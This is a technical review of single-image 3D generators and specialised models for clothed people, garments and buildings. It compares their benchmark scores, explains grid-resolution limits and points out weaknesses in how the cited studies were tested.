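In *Proteus*, Zubekhin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested three generators on 290 scans of clothed people from five datasets. The generators were TRELLIS.2, Hunyuan3D-2.1 and Pixal3D, which refines TRELLIS.2 by tying the shape more closely to the pixels. The researchers rendered each scan from the front and gave the image to each generator. They then scaled each output to the scan's size, aligned the two with iterative closest point and measured the difference.

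They judged that all three generators produce plausible people. The generators' average F-score was 0.76 and their average Chamfer distance was 0.0081. The F-score used a tolerance of 0.01 in a box from −1 to 1, which is 9 millimetres on a person 1.8 metres tall, so roughly three quarters of the surface was within 9 millimetres of the scan. (One table in the main paper gives the tolerance as 0.05, but the appendix gives 0.01 for the same score, which fits the other results better.) When the team fitted a flexible body mesh directly to the real scans, the Chamfer distance was 0.0015, less than a fifth of the generators' average.

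The appendix gives separate scores for each generator. Its Chamfer distances are on a different scale from the overall figure, so they are useful only for ranking. Higher is better for F-score, voxel overlap and PSNR, and lower is better for Chamfer distance and FID.

| Generator | F-score | Chamfer | Voxel overlap | PSNR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRELLIS.2 | 0.788 | 195 | 0.403 | 21.4 | 50.5 |
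| Pixal3D | 0.776 | 208 | 0.399 | 22.0 | 43.5 |
| Hunyuan3D-2.1 | 0.767 | 224 | 0.385 | 19.6 | 74.2 |

The three generators hardly differ in shape but differ more in appearance, where Hunyuan3D-2.1 has about 75% more squared error than Pixal3D. Zubekhin and colleagues report that Hunyuan3D-2.1's method of building surfaces smooths out fine wrinkles and facial detail, while the other two keep sharper clothing folds.

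In the SA-3DAO test on photographs, Hunyuan3D-2.1 had an F-score of only 0.140 at the same tolerance and with similar alignment, less than a fifth of its score here. The subjects differ, and SA-3DAO compares outputs with artists' guesses instead of scans, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of photographs alone. But it shows that a model can do badly on cluttered pictures of many kinds of object and still do fairly well on a clean picture of a person.

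The team thinks most of the remaining error comes from parts of the body that the picture doesn't show, where a generator makes up a plausible surface. A frontal picture of a man in a blazer doesn't show whether the back has a vent, and gives little sign of how far his stomach sticks out. The scores average over the whole surface, so they don't show how much more accurate the front is than the back.

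The test also leaves out most of what makes photographs difficult. The people and their clothes are real, but the camera is simulated. It has a narrow field of view, and the subject fills 95% of the frame. About 210 of the 290 people stand in a pose meant for scanning, typically with their arms held away from the body. Nobody sits behind a table, turns away, moves or has their feet cut off by the frame. The test therefore covers shape shift and some appearance shift but almost no capture shift.

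### Hands and faces on a coarse grid

Chen and colleagues list hands and faces among SAM 3D's limitations when it builds a whole body. The model's first stage works on a 64 × 64 × 64 grid, so for a standing adult 1.8 metres tall, each cell is about 2.8 centimetres wide. Adult fingers are usually less than 2 centimetres wide, so two neighbouring fingers can share a cell. A hand 18 centimetres long and 8 wide covers about six cells by three, and an eye takes up about one. If the person raises an arm, the figure becomes about 2.2 metres tall and the cells grow to 3.4 centimetres.

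A later stage adds detail inside the occupied cells. SAM 3D can place up to 32 Gaussian splats in each one, enough to show the curve of a forearm or a crease in a sleeve. But a hand makes up only about 2% of the body's surface, so it gets about 2% of the splats. If the first stage has filled the gaps between the fingers, the later stage has to reopen them using very little information.

Chen and colleagues report that the model does much better on a picture of just a hand or a head. This is because the grid then covers a smaller area. When a hand 18 centimetres long fills it, each cell is 2.8 millimetres wide, a tenth of the width for a whole body. The problem is therefore partly resolution, not just distribution shift, and training on more photographs of people wouldn't add any cells. They suggest raising the output resolution, building the object in parts, or adding a model that sharpens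 the result.

Reconstruction models have a similar limit. Hu and colleagues trained a model for people with triplanes of 32 and 96 cells per side, or about 5.6 and 1.9 centimetres per cell for the same person. The finer triplane lowered LPIPS by 6.5%. They note that general reconstruction models commonly use 32 cells, but that people need more. TRELLIS.2's finest grid has 1,536 cells per side, so each cell would be just over a millimetre wide for a standing adult.

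### What a body template supplies

Researchers who work only on people often start from a body template, a standard human mesh with a skeleton inside. One widely used template, SMPL-X, has about 10,000 vertices and 55 joints. Ten numbers set the person's build, and a rotation at each joint sets the pose. In simplified form, the position of vertex $i$ is

$$x_i=\sum_k w_{ik}\,G_k\,(v_i+\Delta_i)$$

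Here $v_i$ is the vertex on an undressed body of the right build, standing in a neutral pose, and $G_k$ is the movement of bone $k$. The weights $w_{ik}$, which add up to 1, set how much each bone's movement affects the vertex. A vertex on the inside of the elbow might follow the upper arm and the forearm equally. The offset $\Delta_i$ moves the vertex outwards to account for clothing and is zero for a bare body.

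A body template has built-in facts that a general generator has to learn from examples. Every output has two arms and five fingers per hand, even when they are hidden behind the person's back. It comes with a skeleton, so an animator can make it walk. Each numbered vertex marks the same point on every body, so a model can compare people point by point.

*SAM 3D Body* (Yang, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approach can work well on real photographs. From one picture, the model predicts the person's skeleton, pose and build, as well as the camera. A separate decoder for the hands can work from close-up crops, which avoids the resolution problem that SAM 3D has with whole bodies. The output is a body mesh without clothes, hair or colour, so SAM 3D Body can't replace an image-to-3D model, but it can give one a reliable starting shape.

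Template fitting also makes real photographs easier to label, because a person only has to mark joints such as the elbow. Trained annotators corrected the model's guesses for the joints, and software then fitted the template to those joints and to 595 denser points on the body. A vision-language model searched tens of millions of images for difficult cases, such as dancers, people partly hidden by objects, and blurred or distant figures. Adding images from multi-camera studios and synthetic data brought the training set to 7 million images. Participants in a 7,800-person study preferred the model's results to those of earlier body-recovery models by about 5:1.

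Templates have weaknesses too. Loose clothing hides the joints, and most of the body-recovery methods tested in *ClothHMR* (2025) get the pose wrong on people wearing it. *Investigating Anthropometric Fidelity in SAM 3D Body* (2026) shows persistent errors on people with distinctive body types, which a template built around typical proportions may not fit well.

Photographs of several people bring further problems. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Human Interaction-Aware 3D Reconstruction from a Single Image*, note that most methods for reconstructing people assume an orthographic view, in which things look the same size at any distance. But in a real photograph, if someone two metres from the camera reaches 60 centimetres towards it, the hand is 1.4 metres away and looks about 43% larger than it would beside the body. A method that assumes an orthographic view therefore makes the hand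 too large.

The HUG3D system first fits a body template to each person and estimates the camera parameters. It uses these to redraw the visible surfaces from three standard viewpoints without perspective. An image generator, guided by the templates' poses, then draws complete pictures from six viewpoints, filling in the parts of each person that another hides. Finally, the system adjusts the shapes, using the templates to work out which body parts touch and penalising bodies that pass through each other. General generators that build one object at a time lack this information about contact between people.

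### General models against human-specific ones

Models designed for people don't always produce better results than general ones. Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of image-to-3D model using frontal renderings from three collections of scans. The table shows F-scores out of 100, where higher is better. These scores can't be compared with those above because the *Proteus* test used a different tolerance.

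| Model | Kind | CustomHumans | THuman2 | 2K2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF3D | general | 39.6 | 43.8 | 50.9 |
| Hunyuan3D 2.0 | general | 38.4 | 43.9 | 53.9 |
| TRELLIS | general | 32.8 | 37.9 | 48.8 |
| SiTH | people only | 36.8 | 39.7 | 42.9 |
| ECON | people only | 33.4 | 31.3 | 32.9 |
| SIFU | people only | 27.6 | 27.5 | 29.8 |
| HumanNOVA | people only | 61.4 | 61.9 | 60.7 |

SF3D and Hunyuan3D 2.0 beat the three older human-specific methods on every collection, even though those methods use a body template. The team's own model, HumanNOVA, beat all the other methods by a wide margin. HumanNOVA is a large reconstruction model that takes a picture and an estimated body mesh as input, and it was trained on about 100,000 human assets in addition to 5,000 scans.

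HumanNOVA had an advantage because its 5,000 training scans came from the same three collections as the test scans. In the *Proteus* test, which used a different mix of scans, its F-score was 0.66, below the general generators' average of 0.76. But that comparison put HumanNOVA at a disadvantage, because Zubekhin and colleagues scaled, rotated and shifted each generator's output to match the scan, while they gave HumanNOVA one fixed rotation and scale for all 290 people and aligned only its position. SiTH and SIFU scored 0.76 and 0.81 in the same test, but they were helped by a body mesh that the team had fitted to the true scan, which a user with a single photograph wouldn't have.

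The clearest result is that general models improve a lot when they train on people. Hu and colleagues trained Real3D, the model trained on renderings and single photographs, further on their human data. Its squared error on frontal pictures from the three collections fell by 48% to 60%. *SyncHuman* (2025) reports a similar gain for TRELLIS, whose PSNR rose from 17.1 to 20.3 decibels after further training on human scans. Both tests used scans, so it is unclear how much of the gain carries over to photographs.

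The training data seem to matter more than the body template. When Hu and colleagues left out HumanNOVA's body mesh, LPIPS got only about 2% worse, but when they kept only a quarter of the additional human data, it got 11% worse. They made the additional data by putting existing digital characters into poses recorded from real people, and by fitting Gaussian splats to footage from multi-camera studios, which gave them real skin and cloth from any viewpoint. They report that the characters mainly added variety of pose and the studio footage mainly added realism.

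Comparisons on real photographs are mostly by eye, because nobody has a scan of the person photographed. *HumanOrbit* (2026) shows results for two photographs from a fashion dataset. InstantMesh, a general model, left hollow areas in the torso on one. PSHuman, a model made for people, failed to produce the right arm on the other, a half-body side view. *AdaHuman* (2025) includes a preference test on 53 photographs, but it compares only methods made for people. Hu and colleagues also show HumanNOVA on ordinary photographs, where it sometimes painted implausible backs, particularly on dresses and overalls.

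Two photographs are far too few to tell whether general or specialised models do better, but they show that both kinds can make obvious errors, such as a missing arm.

### Teaching other models with generated people

Zubekhin and colleagues ran their generator test as part of a larger project. They wanted to know whether generated people could replace scans as training data, and made about 150,000 of them. The process has five steps:

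1. Software picks a person's age, build, ethnicity, outfit and surroundings from lists and writes a description. An image generator, FLUX.2, draws the person standing with relaxed arms.
2. One of the three generators tested above turns the picture into a 3D asset. Each made a third of the dataset.
3. Software removes layers hidden inside the asset, which make up 40% of its faces on average. It then labels skin, hair and garments with the help of an image model that looks at the asset from 50 sides.
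4. Software fits an SMPL-X body inside the asset and moves the vertices of a finer copy, with 167,000 vertices, out to the clothes. These movements are the offsets $\Delta_i$ in the formula above.
5. Ten automatic checks flag problems such as missing limbs, and the worst 5% of the assets are thrown out.

Making the set took about 106 seconds of GPU time per accepted person, so a single GPU would need about six months for all of it.

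The dataset leaves out skirts, dresses, long open coats, accessories and shoes. The method can't make a skirt, for example, because moving a template's vertices outwards doesn't join its two separate legs into a single surface. The people are also less varied than they look. A sample of 24,000 descriptions includes only adults. The figures all stand in much the same pose, and when the software bends a finished figure into a new pose, the cloth doesn't wrinkle as it would on a moving person.

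The team then trained several models on parts of this dataset, without any scans, and tested them on real ones.

| Task | Measure | Trained on generated people | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed shape from one picture | F-score, higher is better | 0.848 | 0.813 (SIFU) |
| Labelling skin and garments on 4D-DRESS scans | overlap, higher is better | 0.877 | 0.747 (CloSeNet) |
| Body pose from a full scan | joint error | 17.0 mm | 21.2 mm (ETCH-X) |
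| Body pose from one picture | joint error | 47.1 mm | 37.1 mm (NLF-L) |

The labelling result is the strongest. CloSeNet had trained on real annotated scans, and the team also gave it a list of the garments each person was wearing. It did better only when it had that list, and only on scans from its own family of datasets, with an overlap of 0.937 against 0.892.

The first row is much weaker evidence than it looks. The model produces a different answer each time, so the team generated 16 shapes per person and reported the one closest to the true scan, a choice that someone with only a photograph couldn't make. In an experiment with the same design on another part of the data, the average shape had an F-score of 0.73, below SIFU, SiTH and several others. The model also received the body mesh fitted to the true scan, as SIFU and SiTH did. In both pose tests, the reference poses come from the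 team's own fitting method, which may favour models that learned from its output.

These results are still evidence that generators trained on digital assets can make more than toy-like people. If the generated bodies and clothes were badly wrong, a labelling model trained only on them would probably fail on real scans. The results provide little evidence about fingers, though, because the software bends the template's fingers to match the generated asset but doesn't reshape the surface of the hands, and none of these tests scores hands separately.

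Knowledge of real photographs also came from two other models. The image generator determined what the people looked like, and an image model made for pictures of people produced the labels. The 3D generators had to supply only the shape.

The team also applied its picture-to-shape model to a few ordinary photographs. An image editor first redrew each person in the standard standing pose, because the model was trained only on that pose. The team gives no scores for these examples and warns that the editor may invent parts of the person that the photograph doesn't show.

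## Do they work on clothing and other fabrics?

From one front view, current generators can build the overall shape of the clothes on a person to within one or two centimetres of a scan, on average. They do much worse at producing cloth that an animator could use, which is a single thin sheet with open cuffs and hems. Part of the problem is how the models store surfaces, which more realistic training data wouldn't fix.

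Unlike a moulded object such as a kettle, a shirt is a sheet about a millimetre thick with holes for the neck, arms and waist, so it doesn't enclose a volume. It changes shape whenever the wearer moves, and its folds hide some of the surface even from a camera that circles the person. Its look also depends on the weave, the sheen and how much light passes through. Zubekhin and colleagues left the hardest garments (skirts, dresses and long open coats) out of their project on generated people.

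### How a grid stores a thin sheet

Most general 3D generators use a signed distance function, which gives each point of a grid its distance to the surface, with a minus sign if the point is inside the object. The surface lies wherever the sign changes. A shirt has no inside, so these models tend to turn cloth into a closed shell of two layers that almost touch, as Shi, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *AnySurf*. Shim, Lee and Ju (2026) likewise found in *DiffGI* that TRELLIS made thin garments too thick.

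A garment one metre tall that fills the box might have fabric 1 millimetre thick. With 512 cells per side, each cell is about 2 millimetres wide. The sign changes only if a grid point falls within the fabric, so a sheet parallel to the grid disappears about half the time. Software can prevent this by counting every point within one cell of the sheet as inside, but that makes the fabric about 4 millimetres thick.

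TRELLIS.2 avoids the question of inside and outside. Its format, O-Voxel, records which edges of the grid the surface crosses and places one vertex in each cell that the surface passes through. In simplified form, Xiang and colleagues choose the vertex position $v$ by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(n_i\cdot(v-q_i)\big)^2+\lambda_1\sum_j d_j(v)^2+\lambda_2\,\|v-\bar q\|^2$$

where the surface crosses the cell's edges at points $q_i$ with directions $n_i$, $\bar q$ is the average of those points, and $d_j(v)$ is the distance from $v$ to an open edge of the sheet, such as a hem. The first term keeps the vertex on the surface, the second pulls it towards the hem, and the third keeps the solution stable.

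O-Voxel can store a single sheet of any thinness, but two layers in the same cell merge because they have to share one vertex. Two layers 1 millimetre apart and parallel to the grid are as likely to share a cell as a signed distance grid is to miss a sheet 1 millimetre thick. The table gives this probability at TRELLIS.2's three output sizes.

| Cells per side | Cell width, 1 m garment | Chance of losing a layer | Cell width, 1.8 m adult | Chance of losing a layer |
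|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.0 mm | 49% | 3.5 mm | 72% |
| 1,024 | 1.0 mm | 0% | 1.8 mm | 43% |
| 1,536 | 0.7 mm | 0% | 1.2 mm | 15% |

These errors barely affect the usual scores. Each side of the 4-millimetre shell lies 2 millimetres from the true sheet, and Chen and colleagues' F-score tolerance allows 5 millimetres on a one-metre garment. The shell causes trouble in cloth simulation, because the software has to stop the two layers from passing through each other. Shi and colleagues note that this becomes unstable when the layers nearly coincide.

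### Hidden layers and inside-out faces

TRELLIS.2 and Pixal3D, which both use O-Voxel, can generate open surfaces, but their output often contains the hidden inner layers that Zubekhin and colleagues removed from their generated people. These layers do no harm in a picture, but a designer who wants only the jacket has to delete them. Hunyuan3D-2.1, the third generator in the Zubekhin project, always returns a closed mesh.

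TRELLIS.2 also closes some openings itself. Before adding surface colour, its standard process rebuilds the mesh from distances to the surface, and Shi and colleagues show that this step seals open edges.

TRELLIS.2 also often gets the direction of a mesh's faces wrong. Each face has a front and a back, which rendering and cloth simulation rely on. O-Voxel doesn't record which side of the fabric is the outside, so TRELLIS.2 assigns the front by a fixed rule that depends only on the grid axis. On digital garments, it got the direction right 52% of the time, about the same as chance.

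Shi and colleagues tested whether more training would help by deliberately overfitting TRELLIS.2 to 500 garments. The number of stray openings per garment fell from over 1,500 to about 100, but the share of correct faces stayed near 50%. They then changed the format to record the direction in which each grid edge crosses the surface. Converting a mesh to the new format and back kept 95% of the faces correct, compared with 52% for the old format. The fault was therefore in the format, so no amount of real or synthetic data would have fixed it.

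### The flat sheets missing from SAM 3D's pretraining

SAM 3D's training data has a gap that affects fabrics. Chen and colleagues used rules to filter the synthetic assets for pretraining, and one rule removes shapes whose surface hardly changes direction, which they describe as flat and sheet-like. They considered these shapes low-quality geometry that could harm training.

The filter probably keeps most clothing, because a jacket on a figure has surfaces that face every way. A crumpled towel does too. Rugs, flags and curtains modelled as flat rectangles lack such surfaces, so the filter pushes $p(s)$, in the earlier notation for distribution shift, close to zero for the simplest household textiles.

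Later stages may not fill the gap. The pasted renderings and the existing assets offered to annotators came from the same synthetic sources, so a 3D model of a flat rug would most likely have to be made by a generator or an artist.

Chen and colleagues don't say how many assets the rule removed, and they didn't train a version without it. Many of the discarded sheets may have been backdrops or signs, in which case the rule removed little fabric data. Their single score for SA-3DAO doesn't show how well the model does on clothing.

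### General models on digital garments

Two groups have tested TRELLIS.2 on GarmageSet, a collection of 14,801 digital garments made for simulation. Both tests use computer-made pictures as input.

Shim and colleagues at the fashion software company CLO Virtual Fashion compared TRELLIS and TRELLIS.2 with their own model, DiffGI. DiffGI represents a garment as an image of separate flat panels, like pieces of cut cloth. Each pixel stores a 3D position and the distance to the edge of its panel, so the result is always an open sheet. DiffGI reached an F-score of 0.48, versus 0.28 for TRELLIS and 0.27 for TRELLIS.2.

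That comparison gives DiffGI a large advantage. It was trained on GarmageSet, and the input was a normal map, a picture whose colours encode the direction the surface faces. DiffGI was trained on such pictures, while the TRELLIS models are designed for ordinary ones. Shim and colleagues also ran DiffGI on real clothing photographs from a set of about 300, but judged the results only by eye.

Shi and colleagues ran a fairer test, using ordinary renderings of 100 garments from GarmageSet and 100 complete outfits, with shoes and accessories, from their own collection, Outfit3D. They also fine-tuned TRELLIS.2 on about 10,000 assets, split roughly evenly among garments, outfits and general objects. AnySurf is this fine-tuned model with a small added network that predicts which way each face points. The last three models in the table generate sewing patterns.

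| Model | Garments: Chamfer | Garments: overlap | Garments: faces correct | Outfits: Chamfer | Outfits: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRELLIS.2 | 0.025 | 0.58 | 52% | 0.024 | 0.62 |
| TRELLIS.2, further trained | 0.013 | 0.77 | 52% | 0.017 | 0.72 |
| AnySurf | 0.013 | 0.77 | 90% | 0.016 | 0.73 |
| ChatGarment | 0.059 | 0.31 | 85% | 0.136 | 0.14 |
| Design2GarmentCode | 0.050 | 0.37 | 84% | 0.143 | 0.15 |
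| SewingLDM | 0.072 | 0.25 | 85% | 0.177 | 0.12 |

Further training nearly halved TRELLIS.2's Chamfer distance on garments, so much of its error came from a lack of training on clothes. The amount of data also mattered. In a smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues trained on only 500 garments, and the Chamfer distance on new garments rose from 0.031 to 0.045.

The three pattern models did worse than the unmodified TRELLIS.2 on Chamfer distance and overlap. On garments, their F-scores were slightly higher (0.95 to 0.97 against 0.93), but the F-score used a loose tolerance of 3 centimetres. The pattern models can't make shoes, which explains some of their poor results on outfits. SewingLDM also worked from a sketch instead of a rendering, and its cloth simulation succeeded in only 28 cases.

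### A garment generator tested on real clothes

The best evidence on real clothing comes from *TERZI* (Bilgiç and Güler, 2026), which starts from TRELLIS.2 and generates only the clothes. It takes a photograph and a body mesh that another program has estimated from the photograph, then builds the garments around that body. A mask can select a single garment, such as the jacket.

Bilgiç and Güler trained TERZI on about 508,000 frames from BEDLAM2.0, a synthetic video collection. Professional designers made the clothes in the videos with fashion software, and a simulator draped them on moving bodies. For the version that accepts masks, half the training pictures showed the person in a different pose from the target. This made the model take the garment's pose from the body mesh instead of the picture.

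In TERZI, Bilgiç and Güler also penalised cloth that passed through the body. On 4D-DRESS, a set of scans of real clothed people, this lowered the share of the garment inside the body from 5.5% to 1.65% for the version without masks. In the real scans, 3.1% of the garment falls inside the bodies fitted to them, so TERZI's remaining error is smaller than the error of the measurement itself.

The tests used 64 frames from 4D-DRESS and 146 scans from CloSe, both datasets of clothed people. The Chamfer distances below are in centimetres and cover only the clothes. The last two columns come from photographs and give the average error in surface direction, in degrees. Lower is better throughout.

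| Model | Kind | 4D-DRESS | CloSe | RICH photographs | 3DPW photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TERZI | garments | 1.48 | 1.20 | 19.1° | 19.6° |
| TRELLIS.2 | general | 1.88 | 1.27 | 29.4° | 28.9° |
| HumanNOVA | people | 2.02 | 1.30 | 20.2° | 20.5° |
| ChatGarment | sewing patterns | 2.71 | 2.17 | 28.5° | 27.9° |
| SiTH | people | 2.76 | 1.62 | 27.2° | 24.5° |
| ISP | sewing panels, fitted to each photograph | 2.88 | 1.91 | 26.7° | 24.5° |
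| ReMu | clothing layers, fitted to each photograph | 3.31 | 1.72 | 31.6° | 25.5° |

TRELLIS.2 came second to TERZI on both sets of scans, ahead of every older model made for people or garments. TERZI was clearly better on 4D-DRESS, but on CloSe the two did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, in Chamfer distance or F-score. A general generator trained on digital assets can therefore reproduce the shape of real clothes fairly well when the whole person is in view. However, TRELLIS.2's F-score on 4D-DRESS was 0.41 at a tolerance of 1 centimetre, so fine folds are often wrong.

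Loose outer layers were the hardest to generate. When TERZI generated garments one at a time on 4D-DRESS, its average error was 2.0 centimetres for jackets and coats and 1.2 centimetres for tops with nothing over them. Bilgiç and Güler don't give separate scores for the general models on loose garments.

TERZI can also dress a body in a new pose, which tests whether a model has learned how cloth moves. On 28 frames, its garments were 1.22 centimetres from the garment actually worn. Scans of the real garment, moved into the new pose by a neural cloth simulator called HOOD, were 1.49 centimetres away. A simpler method, which attaches the scanned garment to the body's skeleton, was only 0.06 centimetres worse than TERZI, a difference that could be chance.

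### Why the photograph scores are weaker evidence

Nobody has a scan of the clothes in an ordinary photograph. For 94 frames from RICH and 128 from 3DPW, two datasets of people in everyday settings, Bilgiç and Güler instead used an image model, Sapiens2, to predict which way the cloth faces at each pixel. They then measured the angle between that direction $n$ and the direction $\hat n$ of the generated surface:

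$$\theta=\arccos(n\cdot\hat n)$$

This measures agreement with another model, which makes errors of its own. It also covers only the visible side, so a coat with the right folds in front and a badly shaped back would score well. It ignores distance too, because two parallel surfaces 10 centimetres apart have an angle of zero between them.

The comparison with TRELLIS.2 is also weakened because TRELLIS.2 doesn't place its output in the photograph. The team had to estimate the viewpoint from the outline, and any error in that estimate adds to TRELLIS.2's angular error. HumanNOVA, the strongest competitor, is only about one degree behind TERZI on average. TERZI's lead is clearer on fine detail, with 38% of its pixels on RICH within 11.25 degrees, compared with 26% for HumanNOVA.

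The frames are also fairly easy because each shows one person, completely inside the picture and reasonably large. Bilgiç and Güler show TRELLIS.2 producing a flat plane when much of the person is cut off, but they give only examples.

TERZI's success on photographs is encouraging for synthetic data, but other parts of the system, including the image encoder and the program that estimates the body, had learned from photographs. Body estimation still limits accuracy. TERZI's error on 4D-DRESS fell from 1.48 to 1.29 centimetres when the body was fitted to the scan instead of estimated.

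### Generating the sewing pattern instead

Another approach is to predict flat panels and seams, then let a cloth simulator stitch the panels together and drape them on a body. *How to Build Digital Humans* (2026), a survey, lists several models that do this from a single image or a sentence. The result is always an open sheet, and someone could in principle cut and sew it from real fabric. But the model can only make garments that its pattern system can describe, and the folds come from the simulator instead of the photograph.

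The measured results on photographs are modest. ChatGarment's average error in the test above was about the same as TRELLIS.2's. *ReWeaver* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the guesswork by using four or more views of the garment. *Image2Garment* (2026) works from one image and also predicts how the fabric behaves when it moves. On real images, its folds look closer to the original video than folds simulated with randomly chosen fabrics, but this is a comparison by eye.

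All of these tests are on clothes. None covers curtains, tablecloths or blankets, which hang from a rail or lie over furniture and have no body underneath to guide the model. Several furniture tests include sofas, but an upholstered sofa is a closed solid that mostly keeps its shape.

### The look of fabric

The scores above measure only shape, not whether a fabric looks realistic. TRELLIS.2 stores six numbers for the material in each cell: three for colour and one each for metallic reflection, roughness and opacity. These can describe a plain cotton shirt or a sheer veil reasonably well, but they can't fully describe satin, whose highlights stretch across the threads, or velvet, which brightens where the surface turns away from the viewer.

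The weave is too fine for the grid. Capturing it takes at least two cells per repeat, so a one-metre garment whose weave repeats every third of a millimetre would need about 6,000 cells along its length. TRELLIS.2's largest grid has 1,536 along each side. An artist would normally add the weave as a small repeating pattern.

Xiang and colleagues tested the appearance of TRELLIS.2's output with 100 AI-generated pictures, which included leather, metal and glass, and no photographs. About 40 people compared the results, and TRELLIS.2 won 66.5% of the votes on the finished look against TRELLIS, Step1X-3D and Hunyuan3D-2.1. The paper reports no separate result for fabrics. DiffGI produces no colour. Bilgiç and Güler suggest colouring TERZI's garments either with each garment's median colour in the photograph or with TRELLIS.2's texturing stage, but they report no scores for either.

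## Do they work on buildings?

General 3D generators usually produce a recognisable building, but often with the wrong height or proportions. Most tests use pictures taken from above. Almost nobody has tested these models on a single photograph taken from the street, which is probably what most people would try first.

Buildings and outdoor scenes make up a fifth of the G-Objaverse assets, so a shortage of examples is not the obvious problem. But real buildings are hard to capture. Neighbouring houses or fences often stop a photographer from walking all the way around a building. Photos taken from the pavement miss the roof, and aerial photos show little of the walls. A photographer standing 10 metres from a 30-metre-high façade is also about three times as far from the top as from the bottom, so the upper windows look much smaller than the lower ones.

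Exact dimensions also matter more for buildings. Few people would notice if a kettle in a game were 5% too tall, but the same error on a 30-metre building is 1.5 metres, or half a storey, which is enough to spoil a study of shadows or views. A photograph doesn't reveal absolute size, so somebody has to supply a known length.

### Half a metre per cell

TRELLIS and SAM 3D both begin with a grid of 64 cells per side. For a building whose longest side is 30 metres, each cell is

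$$\frac{30\ \text{m}}{64}\approx 0.47\ \text{m}$$

A window frame 7 centimetres wide or a gutter 12 centimetres across takes up a small part of one cell. The coarse stage can record a wall, but not that its windows are set back 10 centimetres. Finer grids help, as the table shows for two of TRELLIS.2's output sizes.

| Longest side | 64 cells (coarse stage) | 512 cells | 1,536 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
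| 30 m building | 47 cm | 5.9 cm | 2.0 cm |
| 80 m city block | 1.25 m | 16 cm | 5.2 cm |
| 150 m tower | 2.3 m | 29 cm | 9.8 cm |

The finest grid can in principle represent window frames on the 30-metre building, but the input picture then limits the detail. Noguchi, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *T3lescope* that TRELLIS.2 was trained on pictures of 512 × 512 pixels. If the building fills such a picture, each pixel covers about 6 centimetres, so a window frame is little more than one pixel wide.

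Such details barely affect the usual scores. The F-score tolerance in the SA-3DAO test is 15 centimetres for this building, so a flat wall with painted-on windows could score as well as a wall with real recesses.

### Why height is hard to see from above

Satellite and aerial pictures are available for most of the world, which makes them attractive for building city models. They show roofs and outlines well but contain little information about height. If the camera looks down at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, the roof of a building of height $h$ appears shifted from its base by about

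$$d=h\tan\theta$$

measured along the ground. At 35 degrees, a 20-metre building leans by 14 metres in the picture, and much of its wall is visible. At 10 degrees it leans by 3.5 metres, and from straight above it doesn't lean at all. A model then has to judge the height from shadows, or from what it knows about buildings of that kind.

Jin and Feng (2025) point out in *SAT-SKYLINES* that generators typically train without pure top-down views. Some training sets include them, such as Alibaba's renderings, where one view in 38 is top-down. An overhead picture is therefore an extreme case of capture shift, even if the building is ordinary.

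The SatSkylines paper tested TRELLIS on 500 buildings that players of the city-building game *Cities: Skylines* had made and shared. The shapes TRELLIS generated from top-down pictures had a voxel overlap of 0.44 with the true shapes. Adding a crude block model with roughly the right outline and height to the input raised the overlap to 0.64, with no further training. The paper's own model, which started from TRELLIS, was trained on the game buildings and also received a block model, reached about 0.94.

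The block models were made from the true shapes, so they gave SatSkylines the buildings' heights. For real places, Jin and Feng take outlines and heights from OpenStreetMap, a public map, and sharpen the satellite picture with an image generator, which may invent detail. They had no true shapes for real buildings, so they could only compare the results with Google Earth screenshots by eye.

### Six buildings in New York

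Yao, Mou and Li (2025), in *SAM 3D for 3D Object Reconstruction from Remote Sensing Images*, compared SAM 3D with TRELLIS on six buildings in Manhattan and Brooklyn. They gave each model one picture per building, rendered in Google Earth Studio from about 10 degrees off the vertical. They then rendered each output from three viewpoints and compared the renders with Google Earth's views.

They used two measures, both of which compare sets of pictures. One was FID. The other was CMMD, which uses CLIP features. With $x$ for generated pictures, $y$ for reference pictures and $k$ for the similarity of two pictures' features, it is based on

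$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The result is small when the generated pictures resemble the reference pictures as much as the pictures in each set resemble one another.

SAM 3D had a lower average FID than TRELLIS (225 against 245) and a lower CMMD (1.01 against 1.22). Yao and colleagues also judged by eye that SAM 3D made sharper edges and better roofs, while TRELLIS tended to smooth roofs over.

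The scores only weakly support that judgement. SAM 3D and TRELLIS each had the lower FID on nine of the 18 views. Most of the lead comes from one building. Without it, the FID advantage shrinks to about 2% and the CMMD advantage disappears. Two thirds of the CMMD scores are exactly 0.79, whichever model made the building, so CMMD seems to have barely distinguished the pictures. Both measures are meant for large collections of pictures, but Yao and colleagues calculated them separately for each viewpoint of each building.

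Image similarity couldn't establish that the heights or shapes were right, even with thousands of buildings. Suppose a model rebuilds a twelve-storey tower with ten storeys. The brick, windows and flat roof look the same, so the image features may change very little, but the building is about six metres too short. The reference pictures may also show the wrong heights or shapes, because they come from Google Earth's city models, which are themselves reconstructions.

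Yao and colleagues also rebuilt a whole neighbourhood by generating each building separately and placing it where SAM 3D predicted. The layout was broadly right, but some buildings faced the wrong way. A likely reason, given by Chen and colleagues, is that SAM 3D predicts surface colour without knowing the object's orientation, so it can put the front on the wrong side of a shape that looks the same from several sides. It also predicts each object separately and was not trained to keep neighbouring objects on the same ground plane.

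### One million buildings from 18 cities

3D models already exist for many real buildings, which gives buildings an advantage over kettles and coats. *Any2Building* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) matched such models to real aerial and satellite pictures, producing about one million pairs from 18 cities on four continents. Aligning them took some care because, for example, the sources used different map coordinates and the Boston models were in survey feet.

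City models come in standard levels of detail. Level 1 is a plain block, level 2 adds the shape of the roof, and level 3 adds windows and doors. The models in BuildingWorld-Image are level 2, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a generator gets façades right.

The test set has 2,000 buildings. Half come from Philadelphia, Toronto, Perth and Greater Geelong, which Hou and colleagues kept entirely out of training. The other half come from reserved districts of ten other cities, with a buffer around each district so that no training picture overlaps a test picture.

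The table gives the results from a single overhead picture. Chamfer distance is in thousandths of the building's radius, which is the distance from its centre to its farthest point. The F-score uses a tolerance of 2% of the radius.

| Model | Chamfer distance | F-score | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRELLIS | 54.9 | 49.2% | 10.9 |
| TRELLIS.2 | 65.1 | 31.1% | 10.8 |
| SAM 3D | 55.8 | 44.3% | 9.3 |
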